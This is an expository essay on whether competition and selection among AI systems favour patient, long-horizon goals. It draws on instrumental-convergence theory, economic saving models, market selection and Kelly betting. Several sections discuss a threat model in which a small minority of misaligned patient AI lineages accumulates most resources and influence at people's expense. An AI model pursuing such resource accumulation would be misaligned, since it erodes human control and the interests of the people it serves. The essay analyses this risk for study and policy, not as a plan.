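# Whether selection among many AI systems favours patient, long-horizon goals

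## The argument that patient AI systems would come to dominate

If some members of a population gather resources faster than the rest, and their descendants do the same, the population comes to resemble them, even if no individual changes. According to one version of this idea, AI systems that care about the distant future will save and reinvest, while those that care only about the near future will not, so the patient systems will eventually hold most of the wealth, computing power and influence, however few of them there were at the start. Economists have studied the same claim about investors, and biologists have studied related claims about animals and plants. The claim matters for AI because patience bears on the old worry that such systems might gather power at people's expense.

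### The hope that short horizons keep AI systems safe

That worry rests on a thesis that writers on AI safety call instrumental convergence, which holds that an agent can achieve most objectives better once it has gained power and resources. Turner (2022) formalised the thesis in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* using Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves from state to state and collects a reward in each. Turner proved that in a range of such settings, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent running and its options open.

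But gaining power takes effort and risks discovery now, while the benefits come later. A system whose only goal is to answer the current question correctly gains little from owning a data centre next year and nothing from owning one in fifty years. The hope is therefore that if developers build systems with only short-term goals, or if training happens to produce them, those systems will have much less reason to take power from people.

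According to the argument from selection, the typical AI system does not determine the outcome, even if all of this is true of it. A few systems with long horizons would still have the usual reasons to accumulate resources, and the restraint of the others would leave more for them to accumulate.

### Patience, ability and lifespan

An agent's *goal horizon* is how far into the future it cares about outcomes for their own sake. Its *discount rate* is the yearly rate at which it gives later outcomes less weight. At a discount rate r, an outcome t years away has a weight of 1/(1 + r)^t relative to a present one. An outcome a century away has a weight of about 37% at a rate of 1%, and less than 1% at a rate of 5%. At a rate of 50%, the weight falls below 2% after ten years. A *patient* agent has a low discount rate and so a long goal horizon, while a *short-horizon* agent gives little or no weight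 to anything beyond the near future.

An AI system's goal horizon, or how far ahead its goals extend, is separate from its abilities. Researchers also measure the *task horizon* of AI systems, which is the length of task they can complete, given as the time a skilled human would need. A system with a long task horizon can have any goal horizon. It might do a programmer's week of work and care only whether the program passes its tests this afternoon. In the essay *Long Views Are Coming*, the economist Robin Hanson also treats caring about the distant future and planning well for it as separate things, both of which the winners of a long competition would need. A long life does not make an agent patient either. An AI system that could run for a thousand years might care only about the next ten minutes, since, as Hanson puts it, "even immortals can prioritize the short run".

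### Where selection can act on AI systems

Biologists commonly give three conditions for natural selection, known as the Lewontin conditions. Dan Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), lists them as variation, retention and differential fitness, and argues that AI agents meet all three. Agents vary in their algorithms, data and computing resources. Their traits persist because developers adapt new agents from older versions, and because agents can learn from one another and store and transfer what they have learned. Agents that are more accurate, cheaper or better at preserving themselves are more likely to replace people and other AIs.

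Hendrycks also gives a stricter wording, after the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, which concerns the evolution of one trait at a time. Applied to patience, it requires that AI systems differ in patience, that their copies inherit it, and that the patient ones grow faster. Systems could differ, leave copies and grow at different rates without meeting these conditions. For example, accuracy and cheapness, which head Hendrycks's list of winning traits, could spread through a population of AI systems that all cared only about the present task.

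Selection can also act in several places. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines selection pressures as forces that shape the evolution of systems by influencing how they adapt to the demands of their environment. The most prominent today is gradient descent, the training procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step to improve its score on an objective. Hammond and colleagues liken it to the growth of a single organism. The choices of developers, consumers and regulators about which models to use, ban or copy come closer to what biologists mean by selection. Once a system is in service, developers and users may replace it with one that performs better. Some methods imitate evolution directly. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks an agent from an archive, has a language model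 write a new version of it, and tests the result on benchmarks. Habits may also spread from agent to agent, much as culture does among people.

Selection among AI systems can happen quickly. Hammond and colleagues observe that the length of a generation limits the speed of biological natural selection, while developers can rewrite and recombine an AI system's software almost at will, and agents can pass large amounts of information to one another at once.

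In training, in the market and in deployment, someone other than the AI system chooses between systems based on their performance. A customer who needs a spreadsheet today has no reason to prefer an assistant that cares about the distant future. A patient system might still do well, because it has a motive to please whoever decides which systems to copy. But a short-horizon system that just wants to finish the job will please them equally well, so selecting for performance doesn't favour either one.

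The argument applies most directly to AI systems that hold their own resources and can decide whether to spend or reinvest them. A patient system would gain a larger share of resources even if nobody preferred it, because its holdings would grow while the others' did not. This setting is also the furthest from present practice. Hammond and colleagues report that groups of AI agents already trade million-dollar assets, but an agent that trades for an owner does not own those assets itself.

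### The argument in five premises

Call the copies and successor versions that descend from one AI system, and share its traits, a *lineage*, and call it *spending* when an agent uses resources for what it values now instead of reinvesting them. The argument then runs:

1. Some AI systems are patient.
2. Patient systems spend less and reinvest more than short-horizon systems do.
3. Reinvested resources compound, so patient lineages grow faster.
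4. Copies and successors inherit the patience of the systems they descend from.
5. Nothing removes the leading lineages before their growth has run its course.

The premises imply that patient lineages come to hold most of the resources and influence, whatever their initial share. Testing each premise requires a different kind of evidence.

The argument requires only a tiny minority of AI systems to be patient. Evidence on whether any are patient can come from experiments that offer models a choice between sooner and later rewards, and from how systems behave in use. The argument also requires some variation in patience, and there may be less of it than the number of running systems suggests. Developers spread the cost of training over many copies, so millions of agents may share one model and its discount rate.

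The claim that patient agents reinvest more rests on economic theory, checked against human savers and institutions. In the simplest case it is true almost by definition. Suppose that 100 units, reinvested, become 110 in a year, and that an agent's satisfaction rises in proportion to what it spends. The agent reinvests whenever its discount rate r is below 10%, because 110/(1 + r) then exceeds 100. Real cases are less clear. Crawford (2024) argues in *Should we expect the future to be good?* that people who care about the far future often have more reason to hold back, because they know how uncertain the effects of drastic action are and doubt their own values, while someone with short-term aims may go ahead and reshape institutions for present gain. This objection applies most strongly to scrupulous humans and less to an AI system with a fixed goal and no such doubts. Reinvestment also does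 not require patience, since a system with no concern for the future will reinvest if its owner instructs it to.

For the compounding step Crawford supplies the mathematics. The replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory, follows the shares of competing groups in a population. With two groups, let x be the share of the patient lineages, and let f_P and f_S be the growth rates of the patient and the short-horizon lineages. Then

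dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_P − f_S).

As long as both groups exist and f_P stays above f_S, the right-hand side is positive and x rises towards 1. In one of Crawford's examples, people with long-term values start at 1% of the population and have a growth rate of 1.5 a year, against 1 for people with short-term values. They reach about 10% of the population in five years and 60% in ten.

A gap that wide is a generous assumption. If the patient side grows only two percentage points a year faster, its share takes about 230 years to rise from 1% to a half under the same equation, and at half a point it takes more than 900. The gap must also last. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, notes that technology has lately changed so fast that practices suited to one stage of it have not had time to become dominant before the next stage arrived. A saving strategy that depends on one kind of asset,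 or on one generation of hardware, could likewise become outdated before it spreads. Models of markets and data on returns are needed to establish how large the gap is and whether it comes from patience or from accuracy and a taste for risk.

AI systems seem to fit the argument better than people do when it comes to inheritance. A rich saver's children may be spendthrifts. Assadi points out that AI systems need not age or die, that developers may be able to duplicate them like other software, and that it may be possible to reset them to an earlier state if their goals drift. But a successor need not be a copy. When a company trains a new model from scratch and retires the old one, what carries over depends on the company's data and objectives, and the old model's patience may be lost. Biological theory covers how faithful inheritance must be for a trait to spread, but the evidence for how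 faithful it is among AI systems comes from developers' practice.

The last premise is the easiest for people to make false. An agent's *hazard rate* is its chance, per unit of time, of shutdown, replacement or the loss of its resources. A system with a one-in-five chance of this each year has about a one-in-nine chance of lasting ten years, and if it fails, its savings may go to somebody else. The history of trusts and foundations is relevant here, as are models of AI populations that depend on people for electricity and chips. On a larger scale, Assadi names three conditions that could each in principle stop competition from determining the future: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a defensive advantage so strong that local authorities can ignore their rivals.

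### Christiano and Hanson

The idea came into discussions of AI chiefly through two writers, who both thought it good news. Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, gives two stories about why a future might go well. In one, the decision-makers want good lives for themselves and bargain their way to a pleasant world. In the other, some people have altruistic values and use their influence to create a good one. Christiano argues that self-interest has no special advantage in competition, although many readers of Darwin would expect it to displace all other values and so ruin the second story. He writes that "what natural selection selects for is patience", because anyone who cares about the future, for any reason, has cause to survive, acquire resources and fend off rivals.

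He supports this with three examples. In finance, patient investors eventually accumulate much of the wealth. In demography, people who care more about the future may have more children to influence it, and so make up more of later generations. In government, people who care what the state looks like in a hundred years will use their political influence for that, while others use theirs to win today. If selection is efficient, the most influential people in a thousand years will be those who today care about what happens then.

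The examples are suggestive, but they differ from one another, and Christiano models none of them. Money in an account compounds by itself, but children may not share their parents' goals, and political influence saved for a century may be worth nothing by the time the owner's heirs try to use it. Christiano also writes that patient investors will make higher returns, but it is more certain that they will reinvest more of their returns, whatever the rate.

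Christiano addresses the objection that patient agents have not come to dominate in the past. He answers that animals, including humans, usually follow drives that happened to lead to survival rather than working backwards from distant goals, and that people cannot pass on their values intact. They can only make "very lossy copies" of themselves, and a foundation meant to last has to hire staff, whose own views slowly pull it back towards those of the population they come from. Machine intelligence could remove both obstacles, because its makers might directly control what the next generation values. Christiano therefore calls the rise of patience "one of the most solid features of an uncertain future", though he accepts that various things could prevent it, perhaps indefinitely.

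Hanson's *Long Views Are Coming* reaches a similar forecast by a different argument. It describes history so far as a fierce competition to control the distant future, carried on almost entirely by short-term means. Predators and prey evolved brains that could plan part of a chase. Foragers planned little further than that, and it took a great deal of cultural selection to produce farmers who would store grain for the winter and keep seed for the spring. Organisations today manage modest plans over a few years but fail badly at longer ones. Even machine-learning systems selected for how a game ends mostly play by reacting to the current situation. Hanson argues that if competition goes on long enough, it should eventually produce units that both care about the distant future and can plan for it, and that these should come to dominate. Hanson calls the date when this happens "Long View Day"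 and ranks it among the most important in the future.

Christiano sees concern for the far future as what is scarce. Hanson puts more weight on poor long-term planning, which he blames on incentives. A failed five-year plan can wreck a career, but someone who writes a fifty-year plan may retire before anyone knows whether it failed. Better planning by AI systems would remove the obstacle Hanson describes, but it would not be evidence that any of them care about the far future.

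Hanson welcomes the long view because he thinks its absence is the world's biggest problem, with the world now tolerating avoidable risks to its whole future. He calls the competition a race to the top, in which any firm, city or nation that learns to think further ahead helps the others by helping itself. Two years later, in *Abstract Views Are Coming*, he repeats the forecast and still expects the long view to lead to more sensible decisions.

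### How the good news becomes a worry

The five premises do not specify what the patient agents want. To get from patience to a good future, Christiano adds a claim about humans. He expects that people's interests, setting aside the near-term ones, will look much like their stated moral preferences. He therefore thinks a future built on humanity's long-term interests would be only modestly worse by his own values, perhaps by a factor of ten and probably not by a factor of a thousand. He admits that he bases this mostly on the academics and intellectuals he knows. Even if the claim is sound for them, it does not carry over to an AI system whose goals are an accident of training. Christiano also holds that selection among agents capable of long-term planning would not depend on the content of their values, so it would not favour good values.

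Crawford shows that a small change to the earlier example undoes its optimistic result. Crawford adds a group of fanatics, who care intensely about the future and want something terrible from it. They start at only 0.2% of the population, but their growth rate is 1.8, against 1.5 for the well-meaning group. The well-meaning group now rises to just over 20% and then declines, while the fanatics' share keeps growing. Crawford claims only that nobody has good grounds to rule out such a lead lasting, not that it will last. If the fanatics are misaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with what people want, the optimistic argument becomes a warning. The patient minority has the motive to accumulate that Turner's theorems describe, and the short-horizon majority has little reason to resist, so even if most AI systems are harmless at first, their share shrinks.

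Joe Carlsmith takes the more pessimistic side in a July 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*. He focuses on competition in which winning makes further wins easier, and his extreme case is a set of "locust-like" values that call only for growing and consuming as fast as possible. An agent with these values might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for any other purpose would refuse that trade, and might lose the race as a result. A patient agent in Christiano's sense saves in order to spend later, so if Carlsmith is right, unchecked competition could eventually favour agents that never intend to spend over patient ones.

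Hanson suggests that one way to bring the long view sooner is to release enough organisations from tight human control and subject them to selection for taking it. He concedes that some will object to powerful entities whose preferences differ from those of the humans alive at the time, and the objection gives him pause. But he fears that heeding it strictly may do too much harm, because if ordinary humans discount the future, letting their preferences govern it would leave it neglected. Someone who expects these entities to be misaligned AI systems will think that releasing them would be worse than neglecting the future.

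## Economic models in which the most patient savers end up owning everything

In 1928 Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, published a theory of how much a society should save. He ended it with a conjecture about families that live forever and discount the future at different rates. He expected society to divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". By bliss he meant a level of income beyond which more money adds nothing to satisfaction. His argument covered only an economy in which everyone's spending is already constant, and he did not show that an economy would ever reach that state.

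### Ramsey's conjecture and Becker's proof

Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved the conjecture for the steady state after adding the rule that no household may hold negative capital. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, restate the model. A fixed number of households live forever, foresee all future prices, and earn the same wage and the same return on their savings. They differ in their discount rates, starting wealth and tastes.

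The result follows from a condition on saving. From here on, let r be the interest rate, after allowing for the wear on machines, and let ρ be a household's discount rate. As in the earlier example of 100 units that become 110, a household gains by putting off spending while r is above ρ. It keeps postponing until it expects to be so much better off later that one more unit then would add correspondingly less satisfaction. If u′(c) is the satisfaction that one more unit of spending c would add, then for a household that is free to save or run down its assets

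rate at which u′(c) falls = r − ρ.

Its spending therefore rises over time when r is above ρ, falls when r is below ρ, and stays constant when they are equal.

In a simple example, two households have discount rates of 2% and 5%, and the interest rate starts at 6%. Both want their spending to grow, so they save and capital accumulates. With a fixed number of workers, each additional machine adds less to output than the one before, so the interest rate falls. Once it is below 5%, the second household prefers to spend more now and less later, so it runs down its assets. The first keeps saving until the rate reaches 2%, then holds what it has. If the rate fell any lower, even the first household would start selling, making capital scarcer and pushing the rate back up. The interest rate therefore settles at the discount rate of the most patient household, which by then owns all the capital. The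 second household would still like to spend more now, but it has nothing left to sell and cannot borrow, so it spends only its wage.

How much households differ in patience has no effect on where the economy ends up. If another household is more patient than both, a household with a discount rate of 2.1% ends up with no more capital than one with a rate of 50%. Mitra and Sorger assume that one household is strictly the most patient. If several tie, the argument shows only that they own everything between them, and their patience doesn't determine how it is divided. Such ties would be common among AI systems that share one model.

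Becker's proof, like Ramsey's argument, described a resting point without showing that the economy moves towards it. Later work that also treated time as a series of discrete steps found that it may not. According to Mitra and Sorger's survey of this work, every household except the most patient must repeatedly run out of capital, but it can rebuild its holdings in between. In one example the less patient households' holdings never settle near zero, and in another even the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital. Mitra and Sorger then prove that in Ramsey's own version, where time is continuous, the most patient household owns all the capital from some finite date onwards, wherever the economy started, though their theorem does not give the date.

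The rule against borrowing protects the less patient households. Mitra and Sorger note that Truman Bewley studied an economy without this rule in 1982 and found that every household except the most patient spends nothing after a finite time. A household that can borrow against its future wages ends up owing all of them to its creditors.

### How long patience takes to win

How fast this happens is easiest to see for agents that live on their assets alone. Suppose that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of spending, so that each doubling of spending adds the same amount. The saving condition then says that spending grows at the rate r − ρ. If the agent spends a constant fraction k of its wealth W each year, its wealth grows at r − k, and its spending must grow at the same rate. Hence k = ρ. An agent with a discount rate of 3% spends 3% of its wealth each year and reinvests the rest of its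 return, so that

dW/dt = (r − ρ)W.

Compare a patient agent with a short-horizon one, with discount rates ρ_P and ρ_S. Both earn the same interest rate, so it cancels, and the ratio of their wealth grows at the rate ρ_S − ρ_P. This is the replicator equation that Crawford used, with the gap in discount rates in place of the gap in growth rates. If the patient side starts with 1% of the wealth, it reaches half after

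t = ln(99)/(ρ_S − ρ_P) ≈ 4.6/(ρ_S − ρ_P) years.

With a gap of 4 percentage points, a patient agent that begins with a hundredth of the wealth takes about 115 years to reach half. It takes 4.6 years with a gap of 100 points and about 4,600 years with a gap of a tenth of a point. The starting share matters much less, since an agent that begins with one millionth of the wealth needs only three times as long.

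The same formula shows how selection affects goal horizons. A rough measure of an agent's horizon is 1/ρ, because the agent gives an outcome that far away about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. In each row below, the patient side has a horizon ten times as long as its rivals' and starts with 1% of the wealth.

| Rivals' horizon | Patient side's horizon | Gap in discount rates | Time to reach half |
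|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 years | 90 points | 5 years |
| 10 years | 100 years | 9 points | 51 years |
| 100 years | 1,000 years | 0.9 points | 511 years |

Each tenfold increase in horizon takes ten times as long to spread as the one before. Selection therefore acts quickly against very impatient agents but extremely slowly among patient ones. An agent that had its own wealth to spend and cared only about the next few days would lose almost all of it within weeks. But selection between an agent that cares about the next century and one that cares about the next millennium would take five hundred years of stable property and equal returns, and any small difference in luck or skill could reverse the outcome. This weakens the forecast that the distant future belongs to whoever cares most about it. It gives much less support to the hope that short horizons will keep AI systems safe, because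 a horizon of ten years already gives a system reason to gather power.

Logarithmic utility is a special case. In a more general formula, spending grows at (r − ρ)/σ, where σ measures how strongly the agent prefers a smooth path of spending to a steep one, and the logarithm corresponds to σ = 1. If everyone has the same σ, the interest rate still cancels and the times above are multiplied by σ. If σ differs between agents, the more patient one can fall behind. At an interest rate of 10%, spending grows at 2% a year for an agent with ρ = 2% and σ = 4, but at 5% for a less patient one with ρ = 5% and σ = 1. The first agent cares more about the future, but it expects to be rich then, so it sees little reason to spend less now. In Becker's economy this cannot last, since the interest rate falls until only the discount rate matters. At an interest rate of 3%, the second agent's spending shrinks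 while the first's still grows. Where the interest rate stays high, the more patient agent may stay behind.

### Taxes, changing tastes and death

Under a flat tax on the return to capital, the most patient household still ends up owning everything, because the tax lowers every household's return in the same proportion. Households reduce their capital until the pre-tax return has risen enough to offset the tax.

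Under a progressive tax, patient and impatient households can both keep capital in the long run, as the economist Pierre-Daniel Sarte showed in 1997. Each household stops accumulating when its after-tax return on further saving falls to its discount rate. Suppose capital earns 8% before tax. A household with a discount rate of 4% saves until its marginal tax rate reaches 50%, which leaves it a 4% return. A household with a discount rate of 6% stops sooner, at a marginal rate of 25%, so it ends up with less capital. This result requires the tax rate to keep rising up to the largest fortunes. If wealth can grow without limit, savers above the top threshold face a flat tax again and can grow ever richer relative to everyone below. The tax office must also know which holdings belong to the same taxpayer. If an AI lineage could divide its holdings among a thousand copies, each copy would pay a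 low rate unless the law taxed the lineage as one.

Preferences could have the same effect without any government. In 1984 Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey studied households that grow more impatient as they spend more. The economy then settles where every household's discount rate equals the interest rate. Suppose one household's discount rate starts at 2% and another's at 4%, and each rises by one point for every extra 10,000 dollars of yearly spending. At an interest rate of 5%, the first ends up spending 30,000 dollars a year and the second 10,000, whatever wealth they started with. Many people would guess that humans instead become more patient as they get richer, in which case wealth would concentrate faster. Whether an AI system would become less patient as it got richer depends on its goal. One that wanted as many proofs or paperclips as possible over all time would have no reason to.

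Finite lives limit how long a patient saver's lead can compound, but only if fortunes break up at death. Ramsey worked through a case in which people care nothing for their heirs, start work with no capital and spend their savings before they die. The patient still save more than the impatient of their own generation, but their lead ends when they die. If two people inherit equal fortunes and live on them, and their discount rates differ by 4 percentage points, their wealth differs by a factor of about five after forty years, but the next pair starts out equal again. A family that leaves everything to equally patient heirs, by contrast, fits Becker's model. An AI system that need not age, and whose copies share its discount rate, resembles such a family. But if its holdings revert to the developer when the developer retires it, it resembles a person without heirs.

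### When machines replace workers

In Becker's economy, impatient people lose their capital but keep their wages. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel consider a world in which wages no longer count for much. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inherited wealth tends to keep growing relative to everything else. They think this claim is wrong about the past but probably right about an automated future.

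They argue that the need for workers used to limit the return on capital. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated hammers, the return on hammers fell and wages rose. In rich countries, capital owners' share of income has stayed between about 20% and 40%, and the rest has gone to workers as wages. Once robots and computers can do all the work, including building more robots, extra capital stays useful however much there is, so the interest rate need not fall and the owners' share of income rises towards 100%.

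The formula for wealth shares then applies almost exactly, because there are no longer any wages. In Becker's model, the less patient households end up with no capital. But in a fully automated economy with an interest rate of 30%, an agent with a discount rate of 5% grows richer at 25% a year for as long as the interest rate lasts. It falls behind an agent with a discount rate of 1%, but it never becomes poor. Whether that is a problem depends on what wealth is for, since the absolute amount matters for buying food and medicine, while the share matters for buying influence over governments or armies.

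Trammell and Patel describe current inequality using the Gini coefficient, which runs from zero for perfect equality to one when a single person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. They put it well above 0.9 for shares in public companies, which should gain more from automation than housing. If everybody then saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks, income inequality would level off at perhaps 0.95, compared with a national record of 0.63, set by South Africa in 2014. But if some people persistently save more than others, for whatever reason, inequality keeps widening. They conclude that the people who end up owning everything will be those who start out richest, are the most patient or behave as if they were, take the right amount of risk, and can bind themselves and their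 heirs to carry on. How much risk to take is a separate question from how patient to be, and it can matter more.

People's finite lives slow the concentration of wealth today, but they would slow it less in a world without wages. At present the young save out of their wages and the old spend their savings, so each new generation gains ownership through work. Without wages, the young would own what their parents gave them, and a family that squandered its fortune could hardly ever earn it back. Trammell and Patel expect people to respond with more trusts and other devices that stop heirs from spending, and they note that AI systems may be able to commit to a policy more easily than people can.

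As a remedy, Trammell and Patel also suggest legally requiring people to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year. American foundations already face a minimum of 5%. In the logarithmic model, a 5% floor makes everyone with a discount rate below 5% spend the same fraction of their wealth, so their fortunes grow at the same rate and selection among them stops. Trammell and Patel think the present minimum would have almost no effect in an automated economy with interest rates many times higher. That is true if the aim is to stop foundations from growing. But to stop more patient savers from outgrowing less patient ones, the floor only has to be as high as the discount rates of the less patient savers it is meant to protect. Savers could avoid the floor by counting investments such as research as spending.

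### The economists' replies

The economist Brian Albrecht doubts, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), that capital owners' share of income would ever get close to 100%. He argues that this would require either that machines replace people perfectly in every task, or that capital grow without limit while workers still earn something. For capital to grow without limit, the return on a new machine must always exceed depreciation plus the return savers require for waiting, however much capital already exists. Rapid progress in AI makes this harder because it makes last year's chips obsolete. If equipment loses 30% of its value each year and savers require another 3%, the next machine must always yield at least 33%. If the yield falls below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital taking 70% or 80% of income.

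This is a good objection to the claim that the wage share of income will vanish, but it does little to change the outcome for impatient savers. Albrecht's model assumes that all savers have the same discount rate, and in its steady state the return on capital after depreciation equals that rate. If discount rates differ, the savers willing to accept the lowest return eventually supply all the savings, as in Becker's result. The most patient would own all the capital, and because capital would earn 70% or 80% of income instead of 20% to 40%, owning it would matter far more than it does now.

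Another doubt is that people may go on wanting things made or done by other people. Trammell takes it up in a later essay, Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), and shows that even a mild preference of this kind could keep wages high. Suppose that satisfaction from machine-made goods K and human-made goods L is

u(K, L) = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

Machine-made goods can supply up to ten units of satisfaction and human-made goods only one. But as K grows without limit, people get nearly all the satisfaction that machines can give, while the number of human performers stays fixed, so the share of spending that goes to human labour rises towards 100%. Trammell still expects labour's share to fall. Natural resources and other things besides human work will also stay scarce. Concerts take up time that people could spend on better entertainment. And some buyers never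 have enough of what machines provide. Trammell's example is a utilitarian who uses capital to create happy artificial minds and values each additional one as much as the last. One such person, accumulating without limit, could in principle push the owners' share to 100%. Patient AI systems might be buyers of the same kind, in which case the more of the world's wealth they held, the smaller the share of it that would be spent on human performers.

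The disagreement about taxes affects selection more directly. Trammell and Patel call for a steeply progressive global tax on capital, because capital that needs no skilled workers can move almost anywhere. Albrecht answers that even with perfect international agreement, savers who insist on a fixed return after tax will save less, so the capital stock will shrink and workers will bear the tax through lower wages. This objection is strong as long as wages matter. Albrecht also cites the economist Basil Halperin's suggestion that governments could tax consumption or land instead.

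A consumption tax would fund transfers to the poor without penalising saving, but for the same reason it would not stop the most patient savers from outgrowing everyone else. An AI system that reinvested everything would pay no consumption tax. In a note added to their essay, Trammell and Patel concede that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue returned to everyone in equal amounts, is the efficient choice in a simple automated economy, but they add that capital would still end up completely concentrated. Preventing this requires a tax that takes a larger share of wealth as wealth rises.

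Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, plan for that possibility. They describe a late stage of automation in which autonomous AI systems produce most of the economy's value and absorb a growing share of it for purposes that involve no human consumption. Governments would then have to decide how much of a growing stock to take each year and how much to leave, as the managers of a fishery do. In a simple version of the model, the best yearly tax rate on the AI systems' capital equals the rate at which humans discount the future, which Korinek and Lockwood put at around 4%.

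Korinek and Lockwood derive the tax as a way to raise revenue, but it would also slow selection for patience. The wealth of an AI system that spent nothing, the most patient system possible, would grow at the full interest rate r. Taxed at 4% of its capital, the system would grow its wealth at r − 4%, and would no longer gain on an untaxed human investor with logarithmic utility and a discount rate of 4%, whose wealth grows at the same rate. This works only if governments can still assess and collect the tax when those who owe it own most of the wealth.

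### Who owns the assets and who decides to spend them

Trammell and Patel write about rich people, their heirs and their foundations. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that extreme inequality follows from their premises by basic arithmetic, but objects to their unstated premise that the owners will be human. If the law lets AI systems hold property, he argues, the systems that pursue the best returns will get them, and will end up with all the capital even if everyone respects human property. He also doubts that everyone would respect it, because groups with much wealth and little power have often had their wealth expropriated, and humans could become such a group. Some writers nevertheless favour property rights for AI systems, and Mowshowitz mentions Assadi's proposal to grant them so that the systems have a stake in the legal order.

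All of these models assume that each household owns its assets and decides each year how much of them to spend. This assumption is barely mentioned, because human savers usually do both. The discount rate that drives the result belongs to whoever makes the spending decision. Suppose an AI system manages a fortune for a family that withdraws 5% a year. The fortune grows at r − 5%, however patient the system is. Suppose instead that the founder of a trust orders a short-horizon system to reinvest everything. The trust then outgrows its rivals, and the founder's instruction governs a growing share of wealth. An AI system's own patience affects the result only once the system can refuse to pay out.

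## Market models in which accuracy and risk-taking outweigh patience

The households in Becker's model have different preferences, but they all foresee every future price. Real investors make mistakes, and an agent that cares a great deal about the next century can still invest its savings badly. In the early 1950s the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued that competition drives out firms that fail to act like profit maximisers, and others argued that it also drives out traders with poor forecasts. Lawrence Blume and David Easley later called this the market selection hypothesis and tried to prove it.

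Blume and Easley (1992) compared traders who all save the same fraction of their wealth, and found that those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth in the next period eventually own everything. But if nobody invests this way, the best forecasters need not win. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save, and showed that among equally patient traders, those with accurate forecasts prosper. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, also let patience differ between traders.

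### A score for patience and accuracy

Their main result applies to *complete markets*, where traders can bet on every possible outcome, so any two who disagree can back their opinions with money. In such a market each trader has a *survival index*:

survival index = ln β − I.

The discount factor β is the weight a trader gives to the next period relative to the present one, so a factor of 0.98 corresponds to a discount rate of about 2%. I is the *relative entropy* of the trader's beliefs, a measure of how far they are from the truth. It is the average, weighted by the true probabilities, of the logarithm of each outcome's true probability divided by the probability the trader gives it. It is zero for a trader whose beliefs are correct and positive for everyone else. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, show that any trader whose index is below another trader's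 almost surely ends up with nothing. If all traders have the same beliefs, I is the same for all of them and only patience matters, as in Becker's result.

Suppose two agents bet on repeated tosses of a fair coin. The first has a discount factor of 0.99 but believes that heads comes up 60% of the time. Its discount factor contributes −0.010 to its index and its mistaken belief contributes −0.020, for a total of about −0.030. The second has a discount factor of 0.98 but knows that the coin is fair, so its index is about −0.020. The second agent ends up with all the wealth, even though it is less patient.

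With logarithmic utility, each agent saves the fraction β of its wealth and divides its savings between heads and tails in proportion to how likely it thinks they are. When the coin lands heads, the patient agent's wealth rises by 21% relative to its rival's, because (0.99 × 0.6)/(0.98 × 0.5) is 1.21. When it lands tails, the same ratio falls by 19%. After one head and one tail, the patient agent is about 2% worse off relative to its rival. If the accurate agent starts with 1% of the wealth, it typically takes about 450 tosses to reach half. Even after that many tosses, there is about a one-in-seven chance that the patient agent will have increased its lead through luck.

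If the patient agent had made a smaller error and put the chance of heads at 57%, it would have won narrowly, but at 58% it would have lost. There is a limit to how large an error patience can offset. Even with a discount factor of almost 1, an agent that put the chance of heads at 60% would have an index of −0.0204, just below its rival's −0.0202. An agent's advantage from patience can be no larger than what its rival loses through impatience, while the loss from error has no upper limit.

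The effect of error also depends on how often agents bet. If the discount factors in the example are yearly but the agents bet on each of 250 trading days, the error counts 250 times a year and the difference in patience only once. The patient agent's advantage would then offset its error only if it put the probability of heads at no more than about 50.5%. A small difference in patience therefore matters little among agents that trade often, unless they forecast almost equally well.

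Accuracy outweighs patience in the long run only if the patient agent keeps making the same mistakes. An agent that starts with no idea of the coin's bias and updates on each toss makes smaller and smaller errors, so its total loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of tosses. After 10,000 tosses, its log wealth is about 4 units below that of an agent that knew the bias from the start. Over the same period, having a discount factor of 0.99 rather than 0.98 adds about 100 units.

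### How much to bet

Even an agent with correct beliefs can lose everything by betting too much. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who hears the results of baseball games over an unreliable private wire while bookmakers are still taking bets at even money. Let p be the chance that a bet wins and f the fraction of wealth that the gambler stakes each time. In the long run, the logarithm of wealth grows per bet by

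G = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

G is highest when the fraction of capital bet, f, equals the average profit per unit staked, 2p − 1 (Thorp 2006). For bets that win 60% of the time, that fraction is 20%.

| Fraction staked | Growth in average wealth per bet | Growth in typical wealth per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% |
| 60% | 12% | −8.1% |
| 100% | 20% | ruin at the first loss |

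Average wealth always rises with the stake because it includes a few enormous fortunes that hardly anyone wins. Someone who stakes everything on each of 20 bets has a 1 in 27,000 chance of ending with about a million times their original wealth, and otherwise ends with nothing. Kelly showed that someone who always bets the best fraction of their wealth will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who bets a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead. Betting this way is called *growth-optimal behaviour*.

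A patient agent might have a goal that is linear in resources, such as making as many paperclips as possible by some distant date, so the second million paperclips is worth as much to it as the first. On the last bet, staking everything gives it 1.2 times its current wealth on average, more than any smaller stake would. The same is then true of the bet before that, and so on back to the first. The agent therefore stakes everything every time and almost certainly loses it all, however patient it is.

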